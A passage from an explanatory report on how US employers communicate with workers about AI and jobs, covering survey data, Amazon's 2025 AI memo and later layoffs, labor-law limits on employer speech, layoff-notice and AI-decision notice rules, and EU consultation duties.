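The surveys agree in that their percentages fall in the expected order. Littler's category was the narrowest, covering only proactive, consistent communication aimed at employees worried about AI. More workers reported a clear AI plan (26%), some form of consultation about AI tools (43%) or, in Edelman's international survey, regular communication about the organization in general (55%). If 60% of Littler's respondents had said they communicated proactively and consistently about AI fears, Gallup's results would have made that hard to believe.

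This is a loose test, however. Workers' answers would have fitted a figure of 10% or 25% about as well, and they come from different samples. They also don't cover the main subject of the 17% figure, which is what AI will mean for workers. A company could publish a plan for introducing AI, with dates and a list of approved tools, and its staff could strongly agree that the plan was clear without having been told whose jobs would change.

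Edelman's results also suggest roughly how much employers' favorable view of themselves could have inflated the 17%. On regular communication, the associates' figure was about 70% of the executives'. If the same ratio applied to AI fears, about 12% of workers would say their employer communicates about those fears proactively and consistently. This is only a rough illustration, since Edelman's question was broader and its executives and associates did not necessarily work for the same companies.

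## Why do so few employers raise the subject?

The best-documented reason is that many employers have not decided how AI will change their workers' duties. This can't be the whole explanation, because most employers can already answer workers' questions about layoffs, and most of those answers are reassuring. Carolino reports no reasons from employers, so the other explanations, such as poor coordination with HR, legal caution and fear of alarming staff, rest on indirect evidence or guesswork.

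### Do employers know what they will do?

For its Annual Employer Survey, Littler (2026) asked 303 in-house lawyers, HR professionals and executives in March whether their organizations had taken certain actions because of actual or expected AI use:

| Action | Done | Under way | Considering it | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassessing job responsibilities | 22% | 15% | 37% | 26% |
| Reducing hiring | 14% | 6% | 22% | 58% |
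| Reducing the workforce | 11% | 4% | 22% | 63% |

According to HR Dive (2026), the 63% had not cut jobs because of AI and were unlikely to do so. The other two figures in the last column are what remains, so they may include people who did not know.

The survey's findings on job responsibilities support the idea that employers don't know their plans. Of the respondents, 52% were still reassessing duties or only considering it. Littler suggests that such a review could involve moving routine tasks to AI tools, working out which new skills people need, and changing workflows and reporting lines. A manager halfway through that review can't tell a payroll clerk which of her tasks will be left. Another 22% of respondents had finished, not far above the 17% of labor survey respondents who reported proactive and consistent communication. That would fit a pattern of employers waiting to speak until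 they have decided everything. But the two figures come from different samples, and the employers that had finished were not necessarily the ones that talked.

By contrast, 78% of respondents could have given their workers a fairly definite answer about layoffs, as 15% had cut jobs or were doing so and 63% thought cuts unlikely. If the employers in the labor survey were similar, at least 46% of them expected no AI-related layoffs but did not report communicating proactively and consistently with worried employees. The true share could well be higher, since the Annual Employer Survey included more very large organizations, and 17% of large employers had already reduced their workforce because of AI, compared with 11% of all respondents.

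"Unlikely" is weaker than a promise. Sixty-two percent of the respondents were lawyers, who may not know what the chief executive is planning, and some expectations have probably changed since March. In Europe, the share of employers cutting jobs because of AI rose from 13% to 28%, according to Littler's November press release, *European Employers Face Uncertain Outlook Amid Accelerating AI Adoption* (2026). An American HR director who saw that increase might hesitate by November to repeat what had seemed safe to say in the spring.

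It is also unclear how many employers had plans they could have announced in advance. The press release for the March survey, Littler's *Employers Brace for AI-Driven Workplace Shifts and Rising Risk* (2026), describes the 15% as reducing their workforces or planning to. In the full report, the same 15% is made up of employers that had already made cuts (11%) or were making them (4%). Employers with a firm plan but no cuts yet had no obvious category, and may have chosen "considering".

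An employer that has not made up its mind has less to tell workers, but it can still say that it is reviewing their jobs, which teams the review covers and when it expects to decide.

Employers have written rules about AI despite the same uncertainty. Sixty-eight percent of respondents had a formal policy on using AI at work. In Littler's 2025 survey, 38% had a specific policy on employees' use of AI and another 13% had guidelines. The 68% is four times the 17% in the labor survey, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because a policy requires only one document, while "proactive and consistent" communication takes continuing effort.

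The other measures that Littler lists are also mostly about controlling how people use AI:

- a formal process for reviewing or approving AI tools (55%)
- restrictions on the information that people may enter into them (54%)
- a committee responsible for overseeing AI (45%)
- checks on outside AI vendors (45%)
- training on specific approved tools (43%)
- limits on using AI for certain functions or decisions (41%)

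Many workers probably first heard from their employer about AI through a rule on what not to type into a chatbot. An employer can write such a rule without considering whose job the chatbot might change.

### What could an employer truthfully say about jobs?

The national evidence on jobs lost to AI is mixed, and an employer could tell workers so. In *No Widespread Displacement*, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they did not find that AI was displacing workers across the economy.

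Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with more than 150 million jobs. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend.

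Gallup found that only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the reason. Like Goldman's count, this figure depends on what companies say, because a laid-off worker usually knows only the reason the employer gave. Executives can have motives to mention AI or to avoid it. Investors may like to hear that a company is replacing labor with software, but the remaining staff probably won't.

Layoff counts also leave out jobs that employers never fill. In Littler's March survey, 20% of employers had reduced hiring because of AI or were doing so, compared with 15% that had cut staff. A company that stops recruiting junior analysts without laying anyone off would add nothing to Goldman's count or Gallup's 1%, but it could contribute to the gap that the Stanford researchers found among young workers. This is a likely reason the three results look so different.

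Based on this evidence, an employer could honestly tell its staff that AI has not caused mass layoffs in the US so far, and that the clearest signs of harm are among young people in exposed jobs. But national figures don't justify telling a particular team that its jobs are safe. Call centers, for example, are one of the fields where Goldman sees an effect.

Workers most need information about their own employer, and much of it doesn't require a forecast. The employer knows which AI tools it has bought, which teams use them, whether it has cut jobs or left vacancies open because of them, and whether it is considering more of either. An employer among the 63% that don't expect AI layoffs can say so, as long as it also admits that this could change. It should be careful about presenting "no layoffs" as "no effect", because if it leaves vacancies unfilled, remaining staff may have to do more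 work and junior staff may find fewer positions to move into.

The 22% of employers that were considering job cuts would find it much harder to tell workers the truth. If they said they were considering cuts but had not decided, they would worry everyone, including many whose jobs would turn out to be safe.

### Who inside the company would do the talking?

A more ordinary explanation may be that nobody has the job of talking to workers about AI. Levine's complaint that some employers run AI as an IT project suggests this, but Levine did not say how many do. The survey evidence is circumstantial. A low share of labor relations strategies cover AI, and fewer than half of respondents in March had a committee to oversee it, which may not include anyone from HR.

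On the other hand, 54% of respondents said their organizations used AI in HR, the same share as in IT and cybersecurity and slightly more than in marketing, sales and communications (52%). Only 6% used no AI at all, according to HR Dive. An HR team that uses AI to sort job applications knows something about the technology, but it may have no say over how the finance department uses it.

Leaders may also believe they already communicate enough. This is plausible because Edelman found that executives think far better of management's communication than junior staff do, a gap that probably helps explain why workers hear less than their leaders imagine. But this belief doesn't explain the 17% well, because that figure comes from employers, most of whom did not say that their organization talked to worried employees proactively and consistently. The explanation works only if leaders know that they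 communicate about AI just now and then and consider that enough.

Supervisors see workers every day, but some may avoid the subject because nobody has prepared them for it. The evidence for this is mixed too. Most engagement efforts in the labor survey included manager training, so a general lack of training can't account for most of the silence. The problem may be what the training covers. Only a quarter of respondents to the March survey said their organizations trained employees on the legal, compliance or ethical risks of AI, and even that training would not help a supervisor answer a question about job security.

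Managers are probably no better prepared to discuss AI than to handle much older subjects, which employers still struggle to train them on. In March, 70% of employers said it was a challenge to make sure managers could handle requests for leave and accommodations (adjustments for needs such as a disability or pregnancy), even though the law on these is fairly settled and HR departments have dealt with them for decades.

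Gallup's research suggests that this kind of help is needed, but it does not show that a lack of help causes employers' silence. Harter (2026), in *U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years*, reported that employees were less clear about what is expected of them and felt less cared about at work than before. Harter interpreted these declines as a sign that communication and support from managers are important when employers introduce AI.

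### Reasons to keep quiet

The explanations so far treat the silence as an oversight. Some employers may have chosen it.

Littler blames short-term cost pressures for some of employers' difficulty with engagement, and its March survey offers modest support. Fifty-two percent of respondents said that financial conditions were an elevated concern for their board or leadership, more than for any other issue. But technology transformation, which includes bringing in AI, was not far behind at 46%, nor was workforce risk, which includes employee engagement, at 41%.

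Talking to workers also costs little compared with most of what companies spend on AI. Team meetings take up working hours, but a company that can afford the software can usually afford the meetings. Cost pressure more plausibly discourages these conversations indirectly, because a company that is short of money is more likely to be considering job cuts and so has more to hide.

Another common guess is that employers avoid the subject out of legal caution. A company's lawyers might worry that a written statement about AI and jobs will be used as evidence in a lawsuit over a later layoff, or that a manager will say something unlawful if unions come up. In March, 79% of respondents were concerned about AI-related litigation in the next 12 months. Their main worries were data privacy (49%), discrimination or bias (45%) and state or local AI laws (43%). Only 15% were concerned about lawsuits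 over wrongful termination or displacement related to AI.

That low figure counts against legal caution as a major cause, particularly in a sample made up mostly of lawyers, but doesn't rule it out. When Littler asked about employment lawsuits in general, 56% were concerned about wrongful terminations and reductions in force. A lawyer who expects to defend a layoff will want to control what the company writes about the reasons for it, whether or not AI is among them. Still, Littler's own lawyers publicly urge employers to communicate more. Employers that hold back on legal grounds are presumably getting different advice from their own lawyers or guessing what those lawyers would say.

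An employer may also fear that an announcement will drive away its best people. Suppose a company with 1,000 office staff expects to need only 900 in two years because of AI. About 150 people will leave by then anyway, for other jobs or to retire, so the company can get to 900 without layoffs by replacing only 50 of them. If it announces the plan, more people will look for work elsewhere. The company could then get to 900 but lose many of the employees it most wanted to keep, because those with the most sought-after skills will find other jobs first.

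In March, 92% of respondents said that employees had left for competitors in the previous year. Littler does not connect these departures to AI, and none of its published results show that employers keep quiet for fear of losing staff. That is a reasonable conjecture about employers that expect to need fewer people, but it makes much less sense for the 63%, who could calm their staff by speaking.

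The same hypothetical company has another reason to wait, because its forecast could be wrong. If the AI tools disappoint, it may need all 1,000 people, and an early announcement would have upset them for nothing. If the tools work better than expected, it may want to cut 200 jobs, and workers would remember being told 100. Saying nothing leaves the company free to do either, but waiting mainly hurts workers.

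Many employers probably avoid the subject to keep their options open, but this motive is the hardest to document because few managers would admit to it in a survey. The March results are at least consistent with it. More employers were considering job cuts because of AI (22%) than had made or begun them (15%), and those still considering cuts have the most to gain from delaying the conversation.

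### What happened when Amazon's chief executive spoke

In June 2025 Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, sent employees a memo about generative AI, which the company published on its website the same day. Most of it described Amazon's AI products and the AI agents (software that carries out tasks for people) that Jassy expected to see everywhere. Near the end, he wrote that Amazon would need fewer people in some of its current jobs and more in others. He expected that this would "reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years.

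Jassy wrote that it was hard to say exactly how the changes would turn out over time. Amazon was in much the same position as the undecided employers in Littler's survey, but Jassy raised the subject anyway. The memo gave no numbers and named no departments that would shrink. It advised employees to be curious about AI, attend workshops, experiment with the tools and get more done with "scrappier teams". Jassy wrote that employees who embraced the change would be well placed to have a high impact.

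Some employees were furious about Jassy's memo. Business Insider saw dozens of messages criticizing it in three Slack channels. One employee wrote sarcastically that there was "nothing more motivating on a Tuesday" than reading that AI would take your job. According to Quartz's *Amazon faces worker backlash over CEO's AI remarks*, others called the message demoralizing, asked whether there would also be fewer senior vice presidents, and objected that Amazon was using AI to shrink teams rather than help them do more. At least one credited Jassy, in a way, for having "said the quiet part out loud".

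These messages show that the memo upset people, but not how many. The three channels had thousands of members between them, and Amazon had about 350,000 corporate employees, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon CEO Reveals the Real Reason Behind the Company’s 14,000 Job Cuts*. People angered by a memo are more likely to post about it than people who found it useful. Amazon had laid off more than 27,000 workers since late 2022, so its staff had reason to read the forecast as a threat. Neither Business Insider nor Quartz reported resignation figures, so it is unclear whether the memo led anyone to quit.

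Opposition continued, and more than 1,000 Amazon employees later anonymously signed an open letter warning Jassy and other senior leaders that the company's AI strategy threatened jobs and the environment (Shibu, *Amazon Employees Say Its AI Strategy Threatens Jobs and the Environment*). Even if all of them were corporate employees, they made up about 0.3% of Amazon's corporate workforce.

In October 2025, about four months after the memo, Amazon announced that it would cut 14,000, or 4%, of its corporate jobs. A company blog post linked the cuts to the rise of AI, according to *It's culture, not costs or AI* (Singh, 2025), but later that week Jassy told investors that the decision was "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least" (Axios, *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI*, 2025). He attributed the cuts to culture and mentioned how fast the company had grown. Amazon's total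 workforce, including its warehouses, had nearly doubled from 798,000 in 2019 to about 1.5 million.

The memo and Jassy's later statement can both be true, because the memo was about the next few years and "not right now" doesn't rule out AI causing cuts later. In the memo, Jassy had also called for a leaner company that worked like a start-up, and AI was only one of the ways to get there. The blog post is harder to reconcile with Jassy's denial. Counts of AI layoffs are also fragile, because whether to include Amazon's 14,000 jobs depends on which of its explanations one accepts, and that number equals nearly 7% of Goldman's total of 208,000.

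In October 2026 Amazon was reportedly cutting just under 1,000 more white-collar jobs, mainly in the division that runs its online store (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*). On December 1 it confirmed another round of fewer than 1,000, affecting its Kindle, books, Amazon Business and human resources teams (Betz, 2026, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*). A spokesperson called it a "relatively small number of roles" (KIRO 7, 2026, *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees*), and Amazon again denied that AI was behind the cuts (Grace L., 2026, *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame*).

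Other employers could easily take this as a reason to stay silent. Jassy's forecast brought the company angry messages and bad press, and reporters could compare it with each new round of layoffs. But Amazon might have faced just as much anger when it cut 14,000 jobs in October 2025 if it had given no warning. Amazon is also unusual because it sells AI services. Its public memo about how much work AI can do was partly addressed to customers and investors, and some of the staff's irritation was about that kind of enthusiasm.

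The memo was proactive, because Jassy raised the subject months before the largest cuts. Amazon's communication seems less consistent, because the company attributed the same layoffs first to AI and then to culture. An employee who lost a job in December 2026 had received a general warning about AI almost 18 months earlier, and then heard that AI was not the reason. To act on the warning, that employee needed to know which teams Amazon expected to shrink and roughly when, but the memo included neither.

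## What does the law require employers to say, and what does it forbid?

US law doesn't generally require employers to tell non-union workers how AI may affect their jobs. Employers do have specific duties when a union represents the workers, when a mass layoff is coming and, in some states, when AI helps decide whom to hire, promote or fire. The National Labor Relations Act restricts what employers may say about unions, but it has little effect on what they may say about AI itself.

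### When a union represents the workers

The NLRA requires an employer to bargain in good faith with its workers' union, so the employer generally can't change pay, hours or other working conditions without first giving the union notice and a chance to negotiate. The employer doesn't have to agree to anything. If talks reach an impasse, where further bargaining would be pointless, it can usually go ahead with its final offer.

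It is less clear whether an employer has to bargain over the decision to bring in AI. The leading case is *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1981. First National ended its contract to clean a Brooklyn nursing home over a fee dispute and dismissed about 35 workers who had recently voted for a union. The union asked to negotiate and the company refused. The Court held that First National did not have to bargain over its decision to end the contract, only over the effects on the workers.

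Bargaining over effects can cover severance pay, retraining, transfers and the order of layoffs. The union can't use it to veto the decision, but the employer has to start early enough for the talks to make a difference. Telling the union on the day of the layoffs would normally be too late. When an employer fails to bargain over effects, the NLRB typically orders at least two weeks' back pay for the laid-off workers.

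The Court said employers must bargain over decisions that eliminate jobs for business reasons only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business. In a footnote, it expressly left open how this test would apply to automation.

Unions and employers can each find support in *Fibreboard* (1964), in which the Supreme Court required a manufacturer to bargain before replacing its maintenance workers with a contractor's. A union could argue that replacing support staff with an AI vendor's software is much the same, because the work continues and the employer mainly wants to cut labor costs. An employer could cite Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion, in which he wrote that investing in labor-saving machinery was the kind of decision employers should be able to make without bargaining.

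Employers usually have to bargain over job cuts they want to make because of AI, even if they can choose the technology alone. The NLRB ruled in *Lapeer Foundry* (1988) that employers generally must bargain over the decision to lay workers off for economic reasons, and a union might propose shorter hours for everyone instead. The duty to bargain is clearer when AI sets quotas or work rules, because the Supreme Court in *First National Maintenance* treated both as almost entirely about the employment relationship.

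An existing contract may already give management the right to introduce new technology. According to Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* (2026), a law firm's review of recent rulings, an employer can currently rely on its contract to make a change without bargaining only if the union has clearly and unmistakably given up its right to bargain over that change. Taft expects the NLRB to return to a test that is easier for employers, under which the contract's ordinary language only has to cover the change. A general clause about "methods of operation" might then let an employer introduce AI without further bargaining.

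Employers must also give a union, on request, the information it needs to bargain or to enforce its contract. The union might ask which tasks a new AI tool will take over, when the employer will introduce it and what data it collects on workers. Employers can object that some of this is confidential, but they generally have to discuss a compromise, such as letting the union read a vendor's contract with the prices blacked out. The union may have to explain why it needs information that is not directly about the workers it represents.

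This duty can get unionized workers answers their employer would not have volunteered. But it applies only when the union asks, so an employer could fully comply without being proactive in the sense used in Littler's survey.

### Notice before a mass layoff

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 is the closest federal law comes to requiring employers to warn non-union workers about AI job cuts. Employers with 100 or more employees must give 60 days' notice of layoffs affecting at least 50 workers at a single location, according to the HR association SHRM's summary of the Act in *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*. The layoff must also include at least a third of the site's full-time staff, unless the employer is laying off 500 or more people there or closing the site or a whole operating unit.

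The employer sends the notice to the workers or their union, and to state and local officials. It has to give the expected date of the job losses and say whether they are permanent, but it doesn't normally have to explain why they are happening. A worker whose tasks have gone to a chatbot may therefore learn when her job will end but not why. An employer that fails to give notice can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits, although there are exceptions, such as for business circumstances it could not reasonably have foreseen.

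Employers that cut jobs gradually may never have to give notice. The WARN Act adds together smaller layoffs at one site over 90 days, unless they have separate causes. But it doesn't count workers who resign or retire, or vacancies the employer leaves unfilled. A company could let its office staff shrink from 1,000 to 900 over two years through resignations and retirements without having to give notice.

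New York has a stricter version of the law, which applies to companies with 50 or more employees. The state was the first to use such a law to ask employers about AI. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) explains that employers must usually give 90 days' notice, including for layoffs of 250 or more full-time employees. Smaller layoffs also require notice if they involve at least 25 workers who make up a third of the staff at the site.

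Since 2025, employers filling in New York's layoff notice form have had to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Those that tick it must name the technology. In the first year, no business reported AI as a reason, according to the National Law Review, which concluded that either AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York or businesses were not reporting it.

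An employer can sincerely believe that it is cutting jobs to save money, even if AI allows it to manage with fewer people. It also has little reason to volunteer an explanation that will bring bad publicity, and the state would struggle to prove that it should have ticked the box. New York's count of layoffs leaves out hiring freezes, as other counts do, and also misses small layoffs. The absence of ticks is therefore weak evidence that AI is not eliminating jobs.

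Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a broader federal version in November 2025. Their AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large companies and federal agencies to report regularly to the Department of Labor on workers they laid off and positions they left unfilled because of AI. The reports would not go to the company's own workers, who would benefit only indirectly. In September 2026, Littler still described states as regulating AI "in the Absence of Federal Action".

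California has considered a similar idea, and its Senate voted 28 to 9 for a bill on notice of "technological displacement". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), an analysis for a July 1 hearing, gives as a reason for the bill that policymakers lack reliable data on when, where and how AI is contributing to layoffs and hiring freezes.

### Notice when AI helps make decisions about workers

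State notice rules mostly cover AI that employers use to judge people, such as software that ranks job applicants or flags poor performers. They generally don't apply to AI that does the work itself. A bank that replaced half its call center with a chatbot would not have to notify its staff under these rules unless it also used AI to help choose who would leave.

**Illinois** has required employers since January 1, 2026 to tell workers when they use AI in decisions about recruitment, hiring, promotion, training, discipline, discharge or the terms of employment. Failing to tell them violates their civil rights. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* covers even businesses with only one employee in the state for 20 weeks of the year. Its definition of AI is broad, and would include an ordinary chatbot that a manager asks for advice on whom to promote.

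Lawyers have not agreed whether job applicants must get the notice. Byte Back's *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024) notes that the bill did not explicitly mention applicants. But Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes both the law and the state's proposed rules as covering them.

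Illinois has not yet settled the details of when and how employers must give notice. The Illinois Department of Human Rights announced draft rules in May 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence in Employment*. On June 2 it postponed them to work with other state agencies, and it did not set a new date. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) stresses that the law's notice requirement still applies.

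The draft would have required employers to tell workers the AI product's name and developer, the decision it influences, its purpose, the data it collects and the types of jobs involved. Employers would also have had to say whom to contact and that workers could ask for an accommodation. Seyfarth notes that the draft would have required notice to unions too, and that it covered productivity monitoring and software that assigns work. For now, an Illinois employer could plausibly argue that one sentence in the staff handbook is enough notice.

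Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before employers had to comply. The governor signed the new law on May 14, 2026, and its main duties begin on January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). An employer will have to tell people before it uses software that materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the employer will have 30 days to explain in plain language what role the software played.

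The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives these rights to "consumers", which it defines to include employees. They will be able to correct factual errors in the data and to ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Employers can satisfy the first duty with a prominent public notice, and routine scheduling and workflow management are exempt. Only the state attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules, and until 2030 employers will get 60 days to fix any violation that the attorney general thinks they can fix.

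**California's** privacy agency has rules on automated decisions. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* advises employers to prepare to give people notice, let them opt out and give them access to information about the decision. Employers have until January 1, 2027, to comply. The rules are narrower than the Illinois law because they apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment.

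Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader notice requirement in 2025. The bill would have required employers to give workers and applicants written notice of AI in employment decisions and barred employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or fire anyone, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. HR Dive reported that Newsom objected to the bill because it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even the most innocuous tools.

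The legislature approved a new version in August 2026. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), a press release from the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, focuses on human oversight of firing and discipline rather than on notice. The bill would not take effect if Newsom vetoed it too.

None of these state rules requires an employer to discuss whether workers will keep their jobs, which is what most worried workers want to know. An employer could send every notice on time and still be among the 83% in Littler's survey.

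### What employers may say about unions

Employers may tell workers what they think of unions and argue against unions. Section 8(c) of the NLRA protects views, arguments and opinions as long as they contain no threat of reprisal or force and no promise of benefit. These limits apply whether or not the employer has a union, and they matter most once workers have begun to organize.

A threat can be hard to tell apart from a prediction. In *Gissel Packing* (1969), the Supreme Court held that an employer may predict a union's effects on the business only if the prediction is based on objective facts and is about consequences outside the employer's control. A manager could probably tell workers, truthfully, that a named customer has a policy of leaving suppliers that raise prices. "If a union comes in, we'll just buy more AI" is a threat, because buying more AI would be the company's own choice.

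An employer that promises workers a benefit to persuade them not to unionize interferes with their choice and reminds them who controls the benefit. The problem is less obvious because workers may welcome what is offered. Severance, retraining and a guarantee against AI layoffs would all count as such benefits.

An employer that offers retraining before anyone mentions a union runs much less legal risk than one that first offers it during a union campaign. In a February 2026 case summarized by the NLRB (2026), Amazon had announced improvements to Career Choice, its education program for employees, in September 2021. In November, it promised the improvements to workers on Staten Island, allegedly to discourage them from choosing a union. The board upheld the dismissal of the claim because Amazon had already announced the improvements and nobody had alleged an unlawful motive for the decision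 to make them or for the first announcement.

If an employer that has never asked for complaints suddenly invites them during an organizing drive, the NLRB may infer that it is promising to fix them. A company that has run feedback forums for years can normally continue them. Employers therefore have a self-interested legal reason to start talking to workers about AI before a drive begins.

The NLRA gives workers speech rights whether or not they have a union. They may discuss AI and job security with one another, complain to management as a group and, in general, take their concerns to the press. Supervisors do not have these protections. Taft explains that under a 2023 ruling, a workplace rule is presumptively unlawful if a worker who depends on the job could reasonably read it as discouraging such activity. A blanket ban on "discussing the company's AI plans" would risk being found unlawful,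 though an employer can protect real trade secrets. Taft expects the NLRB to adopt a test that is more lenient toward employers.

### Why a company's AI committee can be unlawful

An employer that sets up a committee of employees to advise it on AI can break the law, even if everyone involved means well. Section 8(a)(2) of the NLRA forbids employers to dominate or support a "labor organization", a term broad enough to include an employee committee that deals with management over working conditions. Congress wanted to stop companies from creating unions they controlled, which many had done in the 1930s to keep independent unions out.

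The best-known case is *Electromation* (1992). Electromation, an electrical parts manufacturer in Indiana, set up "action committees" of employees and managers after workers complained about changes to pay and attendance rules. The committees were meant to propose solutions on subjects such as absenteeism and pay progression. The NLRB found them unlawful because the company had created them, chosen their topics and controlled their membership, and because the employee members were in effect negotiating for their coworkers.

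Whether the committee is lawful depends mainly on whether it is "dealing with" management, by which the NLRB means a pattern in which a group of employees makes proposals and management accepts or rejects them. Suppose a hospital appoints six nurses to an AI committee. The committee is probably unlawful if they suggest limits on how AI may track nurses' productivity and the hospital responds to each suggestion, but probably lawful if they only test a new tool and report software errors.

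Employers can more safely hear from workers by holding open meetings where people speak for themselves, running surveys, collecting individual suggestions or asking a group to brainstorm ideas without making joint proposals. They can also let a committee make decisions itself, since it then has no one to bargain with. Most of the feedback forums in Littler's survey presumably fall within these limits. If the workers already have a union, negotiating with a committee over AI would cause a further problem, because it would bypass the union.

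### Mandatory meetings

As of Taft's review in August 2026, an employer could not require workers to attend a meeting where it gave its views on unionization. The NLRB adopted this rule in November 2024 in a case against Amazon, overturning a precedent from 1948. The NLRB's *Board Rules Captive-Audience Meetings Unlawful* explains that forcing employees to attend under threat of discipline or discharge tends to coerce them. Employers may still hold voluntary meetings on the subject if they tell workers in advance what the meeting is about, do not punish anyone for staying away, and keep no record of who attends.

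The rule may not last, because Republicans gained a 3–1 majority on the board in August 2026, giving them the three votes the board traditionally requires to overturn a precedent. Taft expects them to make mandatory meetings lawful again, but they need a suitable case first. The new majority's first reversal, in September, instead withdrew special protection for workers' outbursts, as reported in Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

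Some states have their own bans, and these are also in doubt. In October 2026 a federal appeals court kept California's ban blocked because it probably violates employers' freedom of speech. The headline of Bruenig's *Ninth Circuit Invalidates CA Captive-Audience Meeting Law* (2026) slightly overstates the decision, since the court upheld a preliminary order and has not made a final ruling. The court's reasoning could still make it harder for other western states to enforce similar laws.

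These rules don't stop an employer from requiring staff to attend a meeting about AI. It can explain a new tool, describe its plans for jobs and take questions during working hours. A problem arises if a manager uses the meeting to argue that workers don't need a union, because the employer is then giving its views on unionization to people who had to attend.

### An example with 200 support jobs

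Suppose a company employs 200 people in customer support at one site and expects AI to remove about 70 of their jobs by the end of the year. Its managers are considering four statements:

| Statement | Without a union | With a union |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will answer most billing questions from March, and we expect to need about 70 fewer people by December." | Safe | Risky |
| "AI won't cost anyone here their job." | Risky | Risky |
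| "We'll pay for retraining for anyone whose job goes." | Safe if no organizing drive is under way | Unlawful if the union had no chance to bargain |
| "If you support a union, we'll replace the whole team with AI." | Unlawful | Unlawful |

If its workers have no union, the company can safely share its forecast about the 70 jobs, as long as it is honest and makes clear that the number could change. The NLRA does not restrict an employer's truthful statements about its own technology plans, even if they upset workers.

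Telling workers that nobody will lose their job is riskier than telling them the bad news, because the company believes the reassurance is false. Most American workers have no contract that guarantees their job, and courts seldom enforce vague assurances. But an employee who turned down another job offer because of the statement might sue. Lawyers for laid-off workers could also use it to argue that the company has been dishonest about why it chose them.

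The company can offer to pay for retraining, and should be ready to keep its word. But if workers have started signing union cards, it can't lawfully make that offer to dissuade them from unionizing. The threat to replace the whole team is unlawful whether or not workers are organizing.

Employers may give facts directly to unionized workers. But if the company announces its forecast of 70 layoffs as settled before speaking to the union, the NLRB could find that it never intended to bargain in good faith. It should notify the union first, provide the information the union asks for, and describe the number as a forecast open to negotiation.

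If the workers have a union, the false reassurance is riskier because the union could use it in bargaining or ask for the documents behind it. The retraining offer is affected most, because retraining pay is a working condition and the company must give the union a chance to negotiate before it promises the staff anything. Without this rule, an employer could win workers' loyalty by going around the representative they chose, though many workers would find it odd that a generous announcement can break the law.

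None of these statements would replace a WARN notice. If the company laid off 70 of its 200 workers on December 31, it would have to give notice by November 1, because the layoff would affect more than 50 people and 35% of the site. In New York the deadline would be October 2. If the support team shared its building with 300 other employees, the 70 would be 14% of the site, and the company would probably not have to give notice under federal law.

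In Illinois, it would also have to tell the workers if it used AI to help choose the 70.

### How the European Union differs

Employers in the European Union have a broader duty to discuss changes like these before making them. Directive 2002/14/EC, which EU countries had to write into their national laws, lets each country choose whether to cover companies with at least 50 employees there or workplaces with at least 20. Covered employers must inform and consult workers' representatives about likely developments in employment, especially when jobs are at risk. They must also consult the representatives about decisions that could substantially change how people work, and try to reach an agreement on those decisions.

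An email after the decision would not count as consultation. The directive gives the representatives no veto, and it lets employers withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the business. National law can add stronger remedies. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, France, ordered a company to suspend new AI tools until it had finished consulting its works council, which represents its employees.

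A separate directive on collective redundancies would also apply to the support team. In countries that use its 30-day threshold, an employer with 100 to 299 workers at a site must consult their representatives if it is considering dismissing at least 10% of them within 30 days. At a site of 200, the threshold is 20 people, far fewer than the 70 in the example. The American company would have to bargain only if its workers had a union. Otherwise, it could wait to tell them until the WARN notice was due.

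EU workers without representatives may benefit much less from these rules, depending on their country's law. The directives set minimum procedures, so a worried employee may still hear nothing useful from her own manager.

Much like the American state laws, the EU's AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a "high-risk" AI system at work. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, promotion, dismissal, monitoring performance, and assigning tasks based on people's behavior or personal traits. A chatbot that answers customers' billing questions would not normally qualify, even if it replaced the people who used to answer them.

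This duty was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2, 2027. Littler mentioned the delay in the headline of its November survey of European employers. The older consultation rules already apply, so a European employer planning to reorganize its support team around AI has to discuss the plan now.

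## Do fears about AI lead workers to unions?

In Littler's survey, 87% of respondents expected unions to use workers' concerns about AI. They were probably right, since unions are already campaigning on the issue. There is much less evidence that those concerns are bringing people into unions. In 2025, employers that had recently faced organizing rarely named AI as a reason for it, and workers and unions have since filed fewer petitions for union elections. But both kinds of evidence could easily miss workers who want a union partly because of AI.

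### What employers heard from workers

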